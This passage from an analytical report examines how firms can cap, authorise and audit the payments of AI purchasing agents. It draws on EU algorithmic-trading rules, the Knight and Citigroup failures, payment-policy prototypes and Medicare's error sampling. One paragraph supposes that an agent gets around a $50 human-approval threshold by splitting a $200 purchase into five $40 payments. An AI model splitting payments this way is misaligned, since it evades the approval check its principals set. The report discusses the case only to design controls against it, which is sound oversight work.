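ESMA's February 2026 briefing explains existing EU rules and doesn't add binding ones. The law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, reports that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends adding soft blocks. RTS 6 never mentions AI, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* points out that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

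ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting a trading system after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This matters for payment agents built on another company's language model, because an update to the model could change what the agent buys even if the firm's own software stays the same.

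These rules have not prevented every failure. Knight's failure came about a year after the American rule took effect, and Citigroup's happened while Britain's version of RTS 6 was in force. After the flash crash in Nordic markets on the day of Citigroup's error in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms limit their orders. They found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The FCA also reviewed firms that trade with their own money. CMS's *FCA* reports that most of these firms understood RTS 6 well but that their compliance varied significantly.

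It's hard to say how often the controls succeed, because enforcement cases describe the days when they failed, and no regulator in these cases counted the mistaken orders that limits had stopped. Citigroup's order is better evidence for enforced limits, because one set of controls stopped most of the money while another stopped none of it.

### Where payments differ from trades

Supervising payment agents is easier than supervising trading in some ways. The hypothetical firm makes 11.6 payments a second, less than 1 per cent of Knight's rate. Knight could also run up positions far larger than it could afford, while an agent that pays from a prepaid wallet can't spend more than the wallet holds. Buying a $2 report also doesn't move the price of reports the way a large order can move a share price.

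But a mistaken payment can lose a much larger share of the money involved than a mistaken trade. A broker that buys the wrong shares can sell them. Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar of its unwanted net positions, and Citigroup lost about 3 cents for each dollar of shares it sold. A firm that pays a fraudster $2 over x402 will probably lose the whole $2. In both fields, kill functionality cancels only what hasn't yet gone through. An exchange often holds orders that a firm can still withdraw, because a trade takes place only when a buyer and seller match. An x402 payer has no such chance to withdraw a payment, so a stop mechanism has to work before the wallet signs.

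Trading also has regulated firms that supervisors can hold responsible. Under RTS 6, a broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must check every client order against limits that only the broker can change. ESMA adds that a firm using another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A bank or card issuer could take on the broker's role for agentic payments. In a purchase over x402, however, the buying firm may hold its own wallet, and the facilitator may only check the signature and pass the payment on. RTS 6 doesn't require either of them to set limits, because it covers only trading in financial instruments.

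Exchanges can also halt trading in a stock, and a companion EU regulation gives their monitoring systems the same five seconds to raise an alert. But an exchange may see only part of a sale. Citigroup's orders went to exchanges in 13 countries, and the complete order was visible only inside Citigroup. Payment agents pose a similar problem because they may use cards, bank transfers and several blockchains, and no operator sees all of them.

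The greatest difference between trading software and AI agents may be in what they decide. ESMA describes a trading strategy as pursuing a defined objective through decision rules that the firm can test. Its orders have a few parameters, such as price and quantity, and the market provides a price to check them against. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it might buy a report on the wrong company. The controls at Knight and Citigroup, which mostly covered size, price and speed, would miss that mistake. The closest trading equivalent to a check that would catch it is comparing the orders that leave the router with the instructions that came in, which Knight did not do. For payments, that would mean comparing each purchase with the task the principal assigned, which is harder to automate when the task is a sentence in plain English.

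Stock markets also close at night, while AI agents can make payments at any hour. Having a separate risk team watch as well, as RTS 6 requires, would raise the number of people needed to cover one screen around the clock from nine to 18. Citigroup couldn't reliably staff its monitoring even for trading hours. The firm had tried for a year to fill a position on the desk responsible, and the error happened on a bank holiday, when the desk's staff were away.

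### Limits on single payments don't limit the total

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so hardly any would have looked alarming alone. At Citigroup, 291 orders were within the limits for individual stocks but totaled $196 billion. Similarly, a limit on each payment an AI agent makes doesn't bound the total loss unless the number of payments or their combined value is also limited.

This is why the American rule requires aggregate limits for each customer and for the whole broker. It also matters which orders the limits count. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they didn't count orders that had been sent but not yet filled. RTS 6 requires firms to count each order against the limits as soon as they send it. A payment limit that counts only settled payments would have the same gap as Knight's, especially for card payments, which can take days to settle.

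Having many agents makes the problem worse. Suppose the hypothetical firm runs 500 agents and lets each spend $10,000 a day, to leave room for busy days. Together they could spend $5 million a day, two and a half times the normal total, without any agent exceeding its limit. If each agent can pay through three providers, and each provider enforces the $10,000 limit separately, the possible total rises to $15 million.

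Agents may also react to the same event. If a supplier announces a shortage, 500 agents could each order a sensible reserve of the same part, leaving the firm with 500 reserves. A limit on the firm's total spending would cap the cost but would not reveal the duplication. Software has to compare the agents' purchases before the payments go out to catch it. If the agents use several providers, usually only the firm has the records to make that comparison.

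## Limits set in advance

A person who can't check a million payments a day can still set limits once on what the agents may buy, from whom and for how much, and have software apply them to every payment. Setting the limits takes the same effort whether the agents make ten payments or ten million. But the person has to foresee what might go wrong, because the software will apply even a badly chosen limit strictly.

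### Three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agentic payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets the request, compares options and proposes a payment. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether that payment may go ahead. In the settlement layer, a card network, bank payment system or blockchain carries out the payment and makes it final.

Davidovic and Tourpe put the fixed rules in the authorisation layer rather than in the agent's instructions or the settlement system. Because a language model's output varies, an agent may usually keep to a limit written in its instructions but occasionally break it. Developers can make the output more predictable, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this still doesn't guarantee the same result every time. Settlement systems are predictable, but they carry out payment instructions without interpreting them, and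 by that stage the payment may be impossible to reverse.

When an agent buys a $2 credit report over x402, the authorisation layer would be the software that holds the signing key and can refuse to sign. The three layers are a design principle, and not every existing system separates them cleanly. In any design, software has to enforce each limit somewhere the agent cannot change it.

### What a person can limit

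The table shows seven kinds of limit, with values that might suit the hypothetical firm.

| Limit | Example | Fault it contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | $500 | A misplaced decimal point | Many small payments |
| Total value in a period | $100,000 an hour | A runaway agent | Slow losses below the cap |
| Number of payments in a period | 50,000 an hour | A loop of tiny payments | A few large mistakes |
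| Payee | 500 approved sellers | Payments to strangers | Wrong purchases from an approved seller |
| Purpose | Credit reports only | Spending on something unrelated | A report on the wrong company |
| Expiry | 31 December | A forgotten agent that keeps paying | Anything before that date |
| Escalation threshold | A person decides above $50 | Unusually large purchases | The approver's own mistakes |

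The limits on the total value and number of payments are both velocity limits, and their effect depends on how the software measures the period. If the $100,000 cap resets on the hour, agents can spend $100,000 just before ten o'clock and another $100,000 just after. A rolling limit, which counts all spending in the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. In AESP, Wang's system for testing each payment against its owner's rules, the daily and weekly limits roll, while the monthly one follows the calendar.

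AESP tests eight conditions in a fixed order: the amount, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether this is the first payment under the policy, the balance that would remain, and the budget for the day, week and month. None of these conditions limits the number of payments or checks their purpose, so an agent stuck in a loop could buy the same $2 report until it ran out of budget.

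Purpose is the hardest of the seven limits to enforce, because software can compare an amount or a payee with a list but can't as easily tell whether a purchase serves a goal. A firm can approximate a purpose limit by allowing only particular products from each seller.

Writing the rules in a standard form also helps. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file in which each rule leads to one of three results: allow, deny or require escalation. An exception to a rule needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit. With a time limit, Citigroup's loosened price trigger would have lapsed unless someone renewed it.

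### Checking one payment

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, set out a detailed checking procedure. They are executives of ChainIT, the company that offers the system, and their paper describes a design without reporting any tests of it. For the $2 credit report, a simplified version would run like this:

1. The software fixes the details of the payment, including the seller, the destination account, the amount and the purpose. From these it computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
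2. It verifies the mandate. The principal must have granted it to this agent, it must still be in force, and nobody may have revoked it.
3. It tests the payment against each rule.
4. It reserves $2 of the remaining allowance, so that no other payment can use the same money.
5. It pays, refuses or escalates. To pay, it issues a single-use credential for this exact payment, and the link to the payment system recomputes the digest before sending anything. To escalate, it keeps the $2 reserved while a person decides, and then repeats the checks.
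6. It records the outcome. A completed payment uses up the reservation, and a cancelled one releases it.

The digest protects human approvals as well as automatic ones. If a manager approves a supplier's invoice and a thief then changes the bank account on it, the new details produce a different digest, so the old approval doesn't apply and the software has to request a new one. An approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's ordinary limits.

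The software can miss a revocation if its information is out of date. For low-risk payments, Blackburn and colleagues let the software rely on a saved copy of the mandate's status, up to an age that the firm chooses. If the hypothetical firm accepted copies up to ten minutes old, its agents could keep paying for up to ten minutes after someone revoked their mandate. At the normal rate, they would pay out about $13,900 in ten minutes.

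A payment system sometimes fails to reply, so the software has no confirmation of whether the payment went through. Trying again could pay the seller twice. Blackburn and colleagues therefore require the software to determine the outcome of the first attempt before it makes a second.

### Two requests for the same allowance

Blackburn and colleagues use the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month with approved cloud-computing suppliers. Late in the month it has $5,000 left, and two proposals for $4,000 arrive at the same moment. If the software only compares each proposal with the balance, this can happen:

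1. The first check reads a balance of $5,000 and passes.
2. The second check also reads $5,000, because the first payment hasn't gone out yet, and passes too.
3. Both payments go out, and the agent has spent $8,000, which is $3,000 too much.

Each check was correct for the balance it used. To prevent the overspending, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, handling one request at a time. The first proposal then reserves $4,000, and the second fails because only $1,000 is left.

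AESP works the same way. It counts a payment as spent once the software releases a signature. If the payment doesn't seem to have gone through, AESP still doesn't return the money to the allowance, because the agent could send the signed payment later. This avoids a gap in some of Knight Capital's position limits, which didn't count unfilled orders.

With $2 payments, one such collision costs only $2. The error becomes serious when the running total updates slowly. If the hypothetical firm refreshed its total once a minute, agents paying at 100 times their normal rate would spend about $139,000 between updates, more than the hourly cap.

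Reservation can also hold a group of agents to one budget. In AESP, an agent that delegates work to others has to set aside part of its own remaining budget for each of them, and every payment they make also counts against that budget. To give 500 agents $10,000 each, the delegating agent would need $5 million. But a busy agent can run out while others have money to spare.

AESP doesn't convert between currencies, however. A $100,000 limit on each of two dollar stablecoins allows $200,000 in all.

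### Signed mandates, cards and wallets

According to Davidovic and Tourpe, a signed mandate in Google's AP2 specifies the agent's identity, the scope and limits of its authority, and the conditions under which it may pay. Blackburn and colleagues explain that AP2 also returns a receipt and ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction with a hash, which works like the digest in their own system.

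If the user approves a purchase at checkout, the mandate can fix the exact item and price. If the agent completes the purchase alone, only the user's advance instructions limit it, and vague instructions give the merchant little to check the purchase against.

A signature also doesn't track spending. A signed mandate for $100 in total looks the same to a merchant whether the agent has spent nothing or $95, so someone has to keep a running balance. Someone could also present the same mandate twice when many requests arrive together. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that prevents this by making AP2 mandates single-use.

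Visa and Mastercard already check every card payment, and both are adapting their networks for agents. Davidovic and Tourpe report that Visa, through Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard, through Agent Pay, are testing purchases that agents assemble within preset limits. Much of the new work concerns identity. In "Know Your Agent" schemes, agents register with the network, sign their requests cryptographically and pay with tokens that stand in for card numbers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, authenticates agents to merchants, which helps merchants distinguish them from malicious bots.

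Knowing who an agent is doesn't limit what it spends, so a registered agent can still buy the same report 40,000 times. Most of the controls that could stop it are older, such as the card issuer's own rules and velocity checks. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that Agent Pay requires a separate card authorisation for each purchase. The issuer can therefore refuse any payment, but they consider the repeated overhead unsuitable for frequent small purchases.

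For blockchain payments, the simplest limit is a token allowance, which lets a named spender move up to a fixed amount. It doesn't restrict how quickly the spender moves the money or what they buy with it. Programmable wallets can run more checks before each payment, including limits on the rate of spending, lists of permitted payees and requests for human approval. They suit x402 better than a token allowance alone, although each wallet counts only its own payments.

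### What the prototypes have shown

There is still very little evidence on how well these systems work. AESP exists as open-source software with 208 automated tests, which show that the code follows its specification. They don't show how many bad payments it stops in use. Wang has published targets but no results:

| Measure | Target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments blocked automatically | At least 90% | None yet |
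| Legitimate payments blocked or sent to a person | At most 5% | None yet |
| Median delay added | Under 200 milliseconds | None yet |
| Unauthorised payments sent to a person | No target | None yet |

The planned test would use 1,500 artificial payment requests, 1,000 of them unauthorised. About 950 of those break at least one rule that the software checks. The other 50 or so each pass every rule but together add up to something the owner would not want, such as spending the whole day's allowance within minutes. Software that caught all of the rule-breaking requests and none of the others would score 95 per cent and beat the target, so a good score would be weak evidence that the software can catch the harder cases.

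The 500 legitimate requests comply with all the rules by design. The test can therefore detect some wrong refusals, such as those of purchases near the budget limit, but it can't measure how often a sensible purchase breaks a rule because the owner didn't anticipate it. Such unanticipated purchases may be the most common source of wrong refusals in a working firm.

The delay target covers the rule checks and the cryptography, but not the time a payment takes to settle or the time a person takes to answer, which AESP limits to 30 minutes by default.

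It is also unclear how the full system would meet its blocking target, because it sends every payment that fails a check to a person, who may approve it. People often agree when asked, as most participants who set rules in advance did in Yan's experiment. Only one of the simpler versions in the planned comparison blocks every payment that fails a check.

### Limits for a million payments a day

The hypothetical firm normally spends about $83,000 an hour, so an hourly cap of $100,000 leaves a margin of about 20 per cent. Suppose a fault makes the agents pay 100 times faster than usual. Without a cap, they would spend $8.3 million in an hour. If the cap resets on the hour and the fault starts just afterwards, they spend $100,000 in 43 seconds and then have to stop.

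A rolling cap is reached sooner because the previous hour's normal spending already counts against it. The faulty agents can spend about $17,000 in the first seven seconds. After that, they can spend only as earlier payments drop out of the 60-minute window. In ten minutes they spend about $31,000, compared with $1.39 million without a cap.

Either version also blocks good payments once a fault has used up the allowance, so one broken agent could halt the whole firm's purchasing. A second, smaller cap on each agent prevents this. If each of 500 agents may spend $500 an hour, a fault in one of them costs at most $500 an hour, and the $100,000 cap limits the loss from faults that affect them all.

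The cap limits the loss in each hour but not how many hours the fault lasts. If the cap resets every hour, a runaway fault that starts at six on Friday evening can cost $6.3 million by nine on Monday morning. The firm could instead have the agents shut off at the cap until someone turns them back on, as the EU's trading rules require after too many repeated executions. That would hold the loss to about $100,000, but the firm might buy nothing all weekend.

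A fault that sends payments at the normal rate never reaches the cap, so the cap would not reduce the $5.25 million weekend loss to the wrong seller. A limit on each seller works much better. If the firm has 500 sellers and pays each about $4,000 a day, it could stop payments to any seller at $10,000 a day. Even if the limit resets at midnight, the wrong seller could receive at most $40,000 between Friday and Monday.

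Spending also varies during the day. If a firm normally spends $125,000 in its busiest hour, a flat cap of $100,000 an hour would block a fifth of that hour's spending. The firm would need a higher cap at busy times, and someone would have to revise it as the business grew.

The firm can set an escalation threshold so that people review the largest payments. A threshold of $50 would be a little above the $36 break-even value. If 1 per cent of payments exceed it, the same 14 reviewers from the earlier calculation can check them at 30 seconds each. Those payments would total at least $500,000, a quarter of the firm's daily spending.

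Fourteen reviewers can clear the queue, but they may approve payments without looking carefully. Each would make 60 decisions in half an hour of steady work, and Wang gives 50 requests in 30 minutes as an example of a load that could lead to this. Spending a minute on each payment would take 28 reviewers. A firm that can't afford that many could raise the threshold instead.

The reviewers also have to be at work when the requests arrive. Under AESP's default rule, a request lapses if nobody answers within 30 minutes. If all 14 reviewers worked the same eight-hour shift and requests arrived evenly around the clock, around two-thirds would arrive while nobody was at work, and nearly all of those would lapse. To avoid this, the firm would have to stagger the shifts to cover all 24 hours, with an average of three or four reviewers working at any moment.

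### Permitted payments with an unwanted total

Zhang and colleagues argue that rules of this kind check each payment separately, so a series of valid payments can still break the principal's intended limits through repetition, splitting or timing. Their criticism is too broad when the limit is a simple total, since their own survey includes wallets that can enforce cumulative limits. It applies better to spending that stays within every total but still isn't what the principal wanted.

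An agent can get around an approval threshold by splitting a purchase. For example, it might propose a $200 purchase, learn that anything above $50 needs approval, and return with five purchases of $40. The agent need not be malicious, as it may only be trying to finish its task. In the three-layer model, the software may give the agent a chance to do this by returning a refused payment for revision. To prevent splitting, the software can add up a day's payments to the same seller before it applies the threshold. An agent could still get around that rule by using several sellers, so the firm also needs a spending limit for each task.

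Restricting payment hours leaves another gap. If AESP allows payments only from nine in the morning, a compromised agent can queue them overnight and spend the entire day's budget within seconds of nine o'clock. Wang notes that the daily limit still caps the loss. Adding an hourly limit would reduce it further and give people time to notice.

Payments that are each within an agent's limits can slowly add up to unwanted spending. Suppose an agent subscribes to 30 data services at $40 a month each, when the team needed only one. The total of $1,200 a month might not stand out in a large budget. A limit on the number of subscriptions would catch this, but only if someone thought to set it beforehand.

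A principal's wishes can also change while the mandate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that people usually grant standing authority once, and nobody checks whether later payments still match what they want. For example, an agent may keep renewing a service for a project that ended in March. An expiry date forces someone to review the mandate, and it works best when it is tied to the task, so that the mandate expires at the end of the project rather than the end of the year.

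Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should also take into account how much an agent has spent, how often and with whom, and tighten its limits when its behaviour changes. This could catch patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, but it would make the limits harder for the principal to predict.

### Broad or misunderstood mandates

Davidovic and Tourpe describe an "instruction gap", in which account holders grant broad mandates and agents then make payments that nobody specifically requested. The account holder bears the cost of an unexpected payment, and the payment service provider handles the dispute.

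One paper gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to buy the latest book on a topic when it becomes available on any platform, at the best price. A person would probably understand this instruction, but it sets almost no limits that software can enforce. It has no maximum price, quantity or expiry date, and it allows any platform, including fraudulent ones. A usable mandate might allow one book, up to $30 including postage, from four named shops, until the end of June. Even this mandate can't enforce "the best price", which depends on how well the agent searches.

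Someone has to turn the request into those terms. If the agent does it, the agent may misread the request, and the software will then enforce the mistake, so the principal should see the finished limits before signing them. A few sample purchases might help too, such as a $28 paperback the mandate would allow and a $34 hardback it would refuse. People may read such a summary, since users of Anthropic's coding agent reject far more plans than individual commands.

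An agent's permissions can also become too broad when several mandates apply at once. In AESP, a payment goes ahead if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Suppose an agent has an everyday policy that allows payments of up to $50 to approved sellers, and someone adds an emergency policy that allows up to $5,000 to anyone. The agent can now use the emergency policy for everyday payments too. Blackburn and colleagues instead require a payment to satisfy every constraint that applies to it. This is safer, but a forgotten restriction can block a payment that a newer rule was meant to allow.

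AESP is meant to reduce the danger by making policies harder to loosen. The owner has to use a fingerprint or face scan to confirm a bigger budget, a wider scope or the removal of the whole payee list. Smaller changes, such as adding one payee, need an ordinary confirmation.

Even clear limits don't protect a principal who has been deceived. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice that looks genuine. Limits also wouldn't stop an agent from paying a fake invoice if the seller and the amount were both allowed.

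### Limits that are too tight

A firm could avoid most of these problems by letting its agents pay only three sellers up to $5 each, but the agents would then do little more than standing orders do. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the alternative "bounded autonomy" and argues that the economic value comes from increasing what people can safely delegate, not from giving agents as much freedom as possible. On this view, a firm should compare the value of the useful purchases a limit blocks with the losses it prevents.

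Agents are most useful when they find sellers that the firm didn't know about, but an approved payee list, for example, rules those sellers out. If 2 per cent of the hypothetical firm's purchases, or 20,000 a day, came from new sellers, refusing them would lose the benefit of the search. Sending them all to people for review, as Blackburn and colleagues would for a new payee, would take about 28 reviewers spending 30 seconds on each purchase.

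The firm could instead let each of its 500 agents spend $80 a day with new sellers without approval. At $2 a purchase, this would cover all 20,000 purchases if they were spread evenly among the agents. The firm could lose at most $40,000 a day to new sellers, or 2 per cent of its spending. People could then review the sellers that received the most money and add the good ones to the approved list.

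A firm can also test a limit before enforcing it, by running the rule over last month's payments and counting how many legitimate ones it would have refused. This takes little effort, and it measures the wrong refusals that AESP's planned test would miss. If the rule would have refused 3 per cent of legitimate payments, a firm that handles a million of them a day can expect to block about 30,000 a day, and it can loosen the rule before enforcing it.

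## Reviewing a sample of payments

People have to examine payments that passed every rule to find the bad purchases that a firm's limits let through, such as a credit report on the wrong company from an approved seller. Testing a limit on last month's payments shows how many good purchases that limit would refuse, but not how many bad ones the existing limits let through. A random sample of a few thousand payments that passed every rule is enough to estimate that number.

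### The chance of finding a fault

If a share *p* of all payments is faulty, a payment picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such payments are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty payment is therefore:

*chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the hypothetical firm's payments are faulty, or 1,000 a day. A random sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one faulty payment, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. These chances would be almost the same if the firm made a billion payments a day with the same fault rate, because they depend on the size of the sample far more than on the total number of payments.

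Reviewers also miss some of the faults in the payments they check. If they notice a share *d* of them, *p × d* replaces *p* in the formula. At the 70 per cent assumed earlier, the chances of finding a fault fall to 19 and 88 per cent, and the firm needs about 4,280 checks to restore a 95 per cent chance. If reviewers noticed only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 3,000 checks would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a fault.

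At 30 seconds each, 3,000 checks take 25 hours, which is a day's work for about four people and costs $750. The same people could instead spend five minutes on each of 300 payments. When faults are rare, the chance of finding one depends on *n × d*, the number of payments checked times the chance that a check catches a fault when there is one. The 3,000 quick checks are therefore better unless a quick check is less than a tenth as likely to catch a fault as a slow one. Quick checks would probably be better for finding duplicate invoices, but they might almost never catch a fault like the report on the wrong company.

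Even the 3,000 checks would include only about three of the day's 1,000 faulty payments. Reviewers could learn from those few that a fault exists, but they would have to search for the rest separately.

### When nobody finds a fault

A clean sample doesn't prove that every payment is sound. If reviewers check *n* payments and find no faults, the 95 per cent upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5 per cent and solving for the fault rate *p*. The approximation is close when *p* is small.

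| Checks, with no fault found | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty payments a day at that rate | Cost of 30-second checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $7,500 |

These bounds assume that reviewers notice every fault. At 70 per cent, 3,000 clean checks leave room for about 1,430 faulty payments a day.

To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 10 of the day's payments are faulty, the firm would have to check about 260,000 of them and find nothing wrong. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, such as a payment to a company under sanctions, which might happen once in a million payments.

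Even if reviewers find faults, the estimate is imprecise. Three faults in 3,000 checks give an estimated rate of 0.1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent, or about 200 to 2,900 faulty payments a day.

### How auditors sample

Auditors have the same problem with company accounts, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on sampling, ISA 530, sets out a method. Applied to the hypothetical firm, it would run roughly like this:

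1. Define the whole set of payments and what counts as a fault. The list should come from the wallets' records, because reviewers working from the agents' own logs could never pick a payment that an agent failed to log.
2. Set a tolerable rate, the highest fault rate the firm would accept. If that is 5 per cent, 59 clean checks are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If it is 0.1 per cent, the firm needs about 3,000.
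3. Select payments so that each one has a chance of selection.
4. Check each one. If the evidence is missing and the reviewer has no other suitable way to check, the payment counts as faulty.
5. Investigate the cause of every fault. A reviewer may set one aside as a one-off only after extra work has made that highly certain.
6. Project the result to all the payments and compare it with the tolerable rate.

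The American equivalent, AS 2315 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is similar. Both standards also allow auditors to choose samples by judgement, but then the formulas above don't apply and nobody can calculate the remaining risk.

Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts, and $2,000 of bad purchases out of $2 million in a day would rarely qualify. A firm that uses their sampling method has to choose a tolerable error rate that suits its own purpose.

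### Choosing which payments to check

A simple random sample of the firm's payments contains almost only small ones. If 1 per cent of payments average $100 and account for half the money, a sample of 300 includes about three of these large payments. Auditors often give each dollar, rather than each payment, an equal chance of selection, which would put about 150 of the 300 checks on the large payments. But a $2 payment would then have only about one chance in 3,300 of being selected, so the sample would almost certainly miss a thief who tests stolen credentials with a small purchase.

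Sampling by group helps when a fault affects one agent or seller. Suppose one of the firm's 500 agents makes 2,000 payments a day, all of them wrong. A random sample of 500 payments has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of that agent's payments. Taking one payment from each agent requires the same amount of work and always includes a wrong payment, though the reviewer still has to notice the error.

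Firms can also send reviewers the payments that software scores as risky. Suppose the software flags 10,000 payments a day, including 600 of the 1,000 faulty ones. Checking 300 of the flagged payments would turn up about 18 faults, far more than a random sample of that size. But reviewers who check only flagged payments will never see the 400 faults among the 990,000 unflagged ones. If the software can't detect a new kind of fault, that fault could keep becoming more common without reviewers noticing.

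Reviewers can remedy this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged payments. A sample of 3,000 has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the 400. Random sampling also makes it harder for a dishonest seller to learn which payments nobody checks.

The firm then has to weight the results. In this example, reviewers would find about 19 faults in 3,300 checks, a rate of nearly 0.6 per cent, because they deliberately looked where faults were more common. Multiplying each group's fault rate by its share of all payments, then adding these together, gives the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

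### Medicare's annual sample

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has used this method for decades. Under its "fee-for-service" part, hospitals, doctors and suppliers submit a claim for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. Private contractors processed more than 1.1 billion of these claims and paid out about $459.7 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to CMS's *What's a MAC*. That is about three million claims a day, three times the hypothetical firm's volume.

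Software does most of the checking before Medicare pays a claim. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes tests for duplicates and more than 4.5 million rules about billing codes, including a type that would reject a claim for trimming 13 toenails. Medicare's contractors must pay a correct and complete claim within 30 days or owe interest. People rarely look at a claim before it is paid. The sample tables in CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) cover about 25,000 lines from doctors' and other outpatient bills, and contractors had given only 30 of those lines anything more than an automated review.

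CMS measures the errors that remain through Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT). CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes the steps:

1. CERT draws a random sample of about 37,500 claims a year, divided among four types of claim. That is about one claim in 29,000.
2. It asks the provider for the medical records. If none arrive in time, the claim counts as an error. The deadline was 75 days and is now 60.
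3. Nurses, doctors and certified coders check whether the contractor paid or denied the claim correctly.
4. Contractors recover overpayments on the sampled claims and make good underpayments. Providers can appeal.
5. Statisticians weight the results to represent all claims.

Dividing payments into groups matters because error rates differ so much between them. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reported an improper payment rate of 24.12 per cent for medical equipment but 3.15 per cent for hospital inpatient stays in the 2025 fiscal year. Equipment made up about 23 per cent of the claims used for the estimate but only about 2 per cent of the money, so an unweighted average would have overstated the overall rate.

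The latest estimate, for the 2026 fiscal year, is that 7.32 per cent of fee-for-service Medicare spending, or $33.96 billion, was improper (Hospice News, *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B*, 2026). The estimate covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025.

CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* puts the previous year's figures at 6.55 per cent and $28.83 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of 5.9 to 7.2 per cent. If the new interval is about as wide, a change this large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rate had stayed the same. So the rise may not be real, but the sample is easily large enough to show that improper payments total tens of billions of dollars.

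### What the estimates have and have not changed

CMS's annual figures fell from 12.09 per cent in 2015 to 6.26 per cent in 2021. The federal payment-accuracy website's page *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS)* attributes a "consistent reduction" over several years to the agency's yearly work on root causes. That description fits the years to 2021 better than those since, when the rate has moved between 6.5 and 7.7 per cent. It's hard to say how much of the earlier fall the estimates caused without a comparable programme that had none.

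Fixing the causes of improper payments can reduce them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays private providers to treat veterans, and in 2020 it paid 78 per cent of that money improperly. By 2025 the figure was 2.4 per cent, after the department dealt with faults in payment processing and eligibility, according to Army Times' *VA reduces improper payments for private health care by 98% since 2020* (2026). These are the department's own figures. Improper payments fell from $7.5 billion to $608 million, a drop of 92 per cent, not the 98 per cent in the headline.

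But an agency can measure a problem for years without solving it. Reason's *The Feds Wasted $186 Billion on 'Improper Payments' Last Year* (2026) cites a count by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in which thirteen federal programmes reported improper payment rates of at least 10 per cent two years running, and six of them had been above 10 per cent for at least four years. Total improper payments rose by $24 billion in 2025, although Fox Business' *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year* attributes this largely to more programmes reporting.

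A programme can comply with federal law while paying out $34 billion improperly. The law treats an improper payment rate below 10 per cent as compliant, and Medicare's rate has been below that since 2017, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026).

These figures also don't measure fraud. Most of Medicare's improper payments are claims with too little paperwork, some of which may have been for real and necessary treatment. CMS also acknowledges that the payments it counts as correct may include fraud its reviewers missed. The reviewers work from records that the provider supplies, and a careful fraudster can supply convincing ones. Reviewers of agentic payments would have the same problem if they relied on the agent's records of a purchase, so they should also check what the seller delivered.

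### Finding faults after the money has gone

The main objection to sampling is that it usually comes too late to stop a faulty payment. Three faulty $2 payments in a sample of 3,000 are worth $6, and the firm may not recover even that. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Annual Report* describes a shift away from "pay and chase", in which the agency pays first and tries to recover improper payments later, and a rule the agency proposed in November 2026 favours earlier intervention over recovery, according to Hospice News.

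However, CMS still samples payments. ExecutiveGov's *Messick* reports that CMS runs over 300 models to detect unusual billing and has also awarded a $109 million contract to support CERT. A firm likewise needs to check whether its limits and monitoring software work. Software can count the payments it blocked but not the bad ones it let through. The firm can estimate how many it let through by reviewing a random sample of the payments that went out.

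Acting on the sample's results can also help the firm find and stop faulty payments outside it. Suppose all three faulty payments went to a seller whose name closely resembles an approved seller's. A person can then search the records for every payment to that seller, block the seller and correct the list of payees. If that was the cause of all 1,000 faults, the firm saves $2,000 a day from then on.

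The objection is much weaker when payments wait in a queue. If a million invoices are due for settlement tomorrow evening, reviewers can check 3,000 today and hold the batch if they find too many faults. The objection is strongest for a single large mistake. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including any given payment, so a firm should rely on hard limits and individual approval for its largest payments.

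### How often to sample

A fault that starts just after a review continues at least until the next one. With the same amount of work, a firm could check 100 payments every day or 3,000 of the latest day's payments once a month. The table shows how long a fault would last on average if it started at a random time and reviewers noticed 70 per cent of the faulty payments they checked.

| Schedule | Fault in 0.1% of payments | Fault in 5% of payments |
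|---|---|---|
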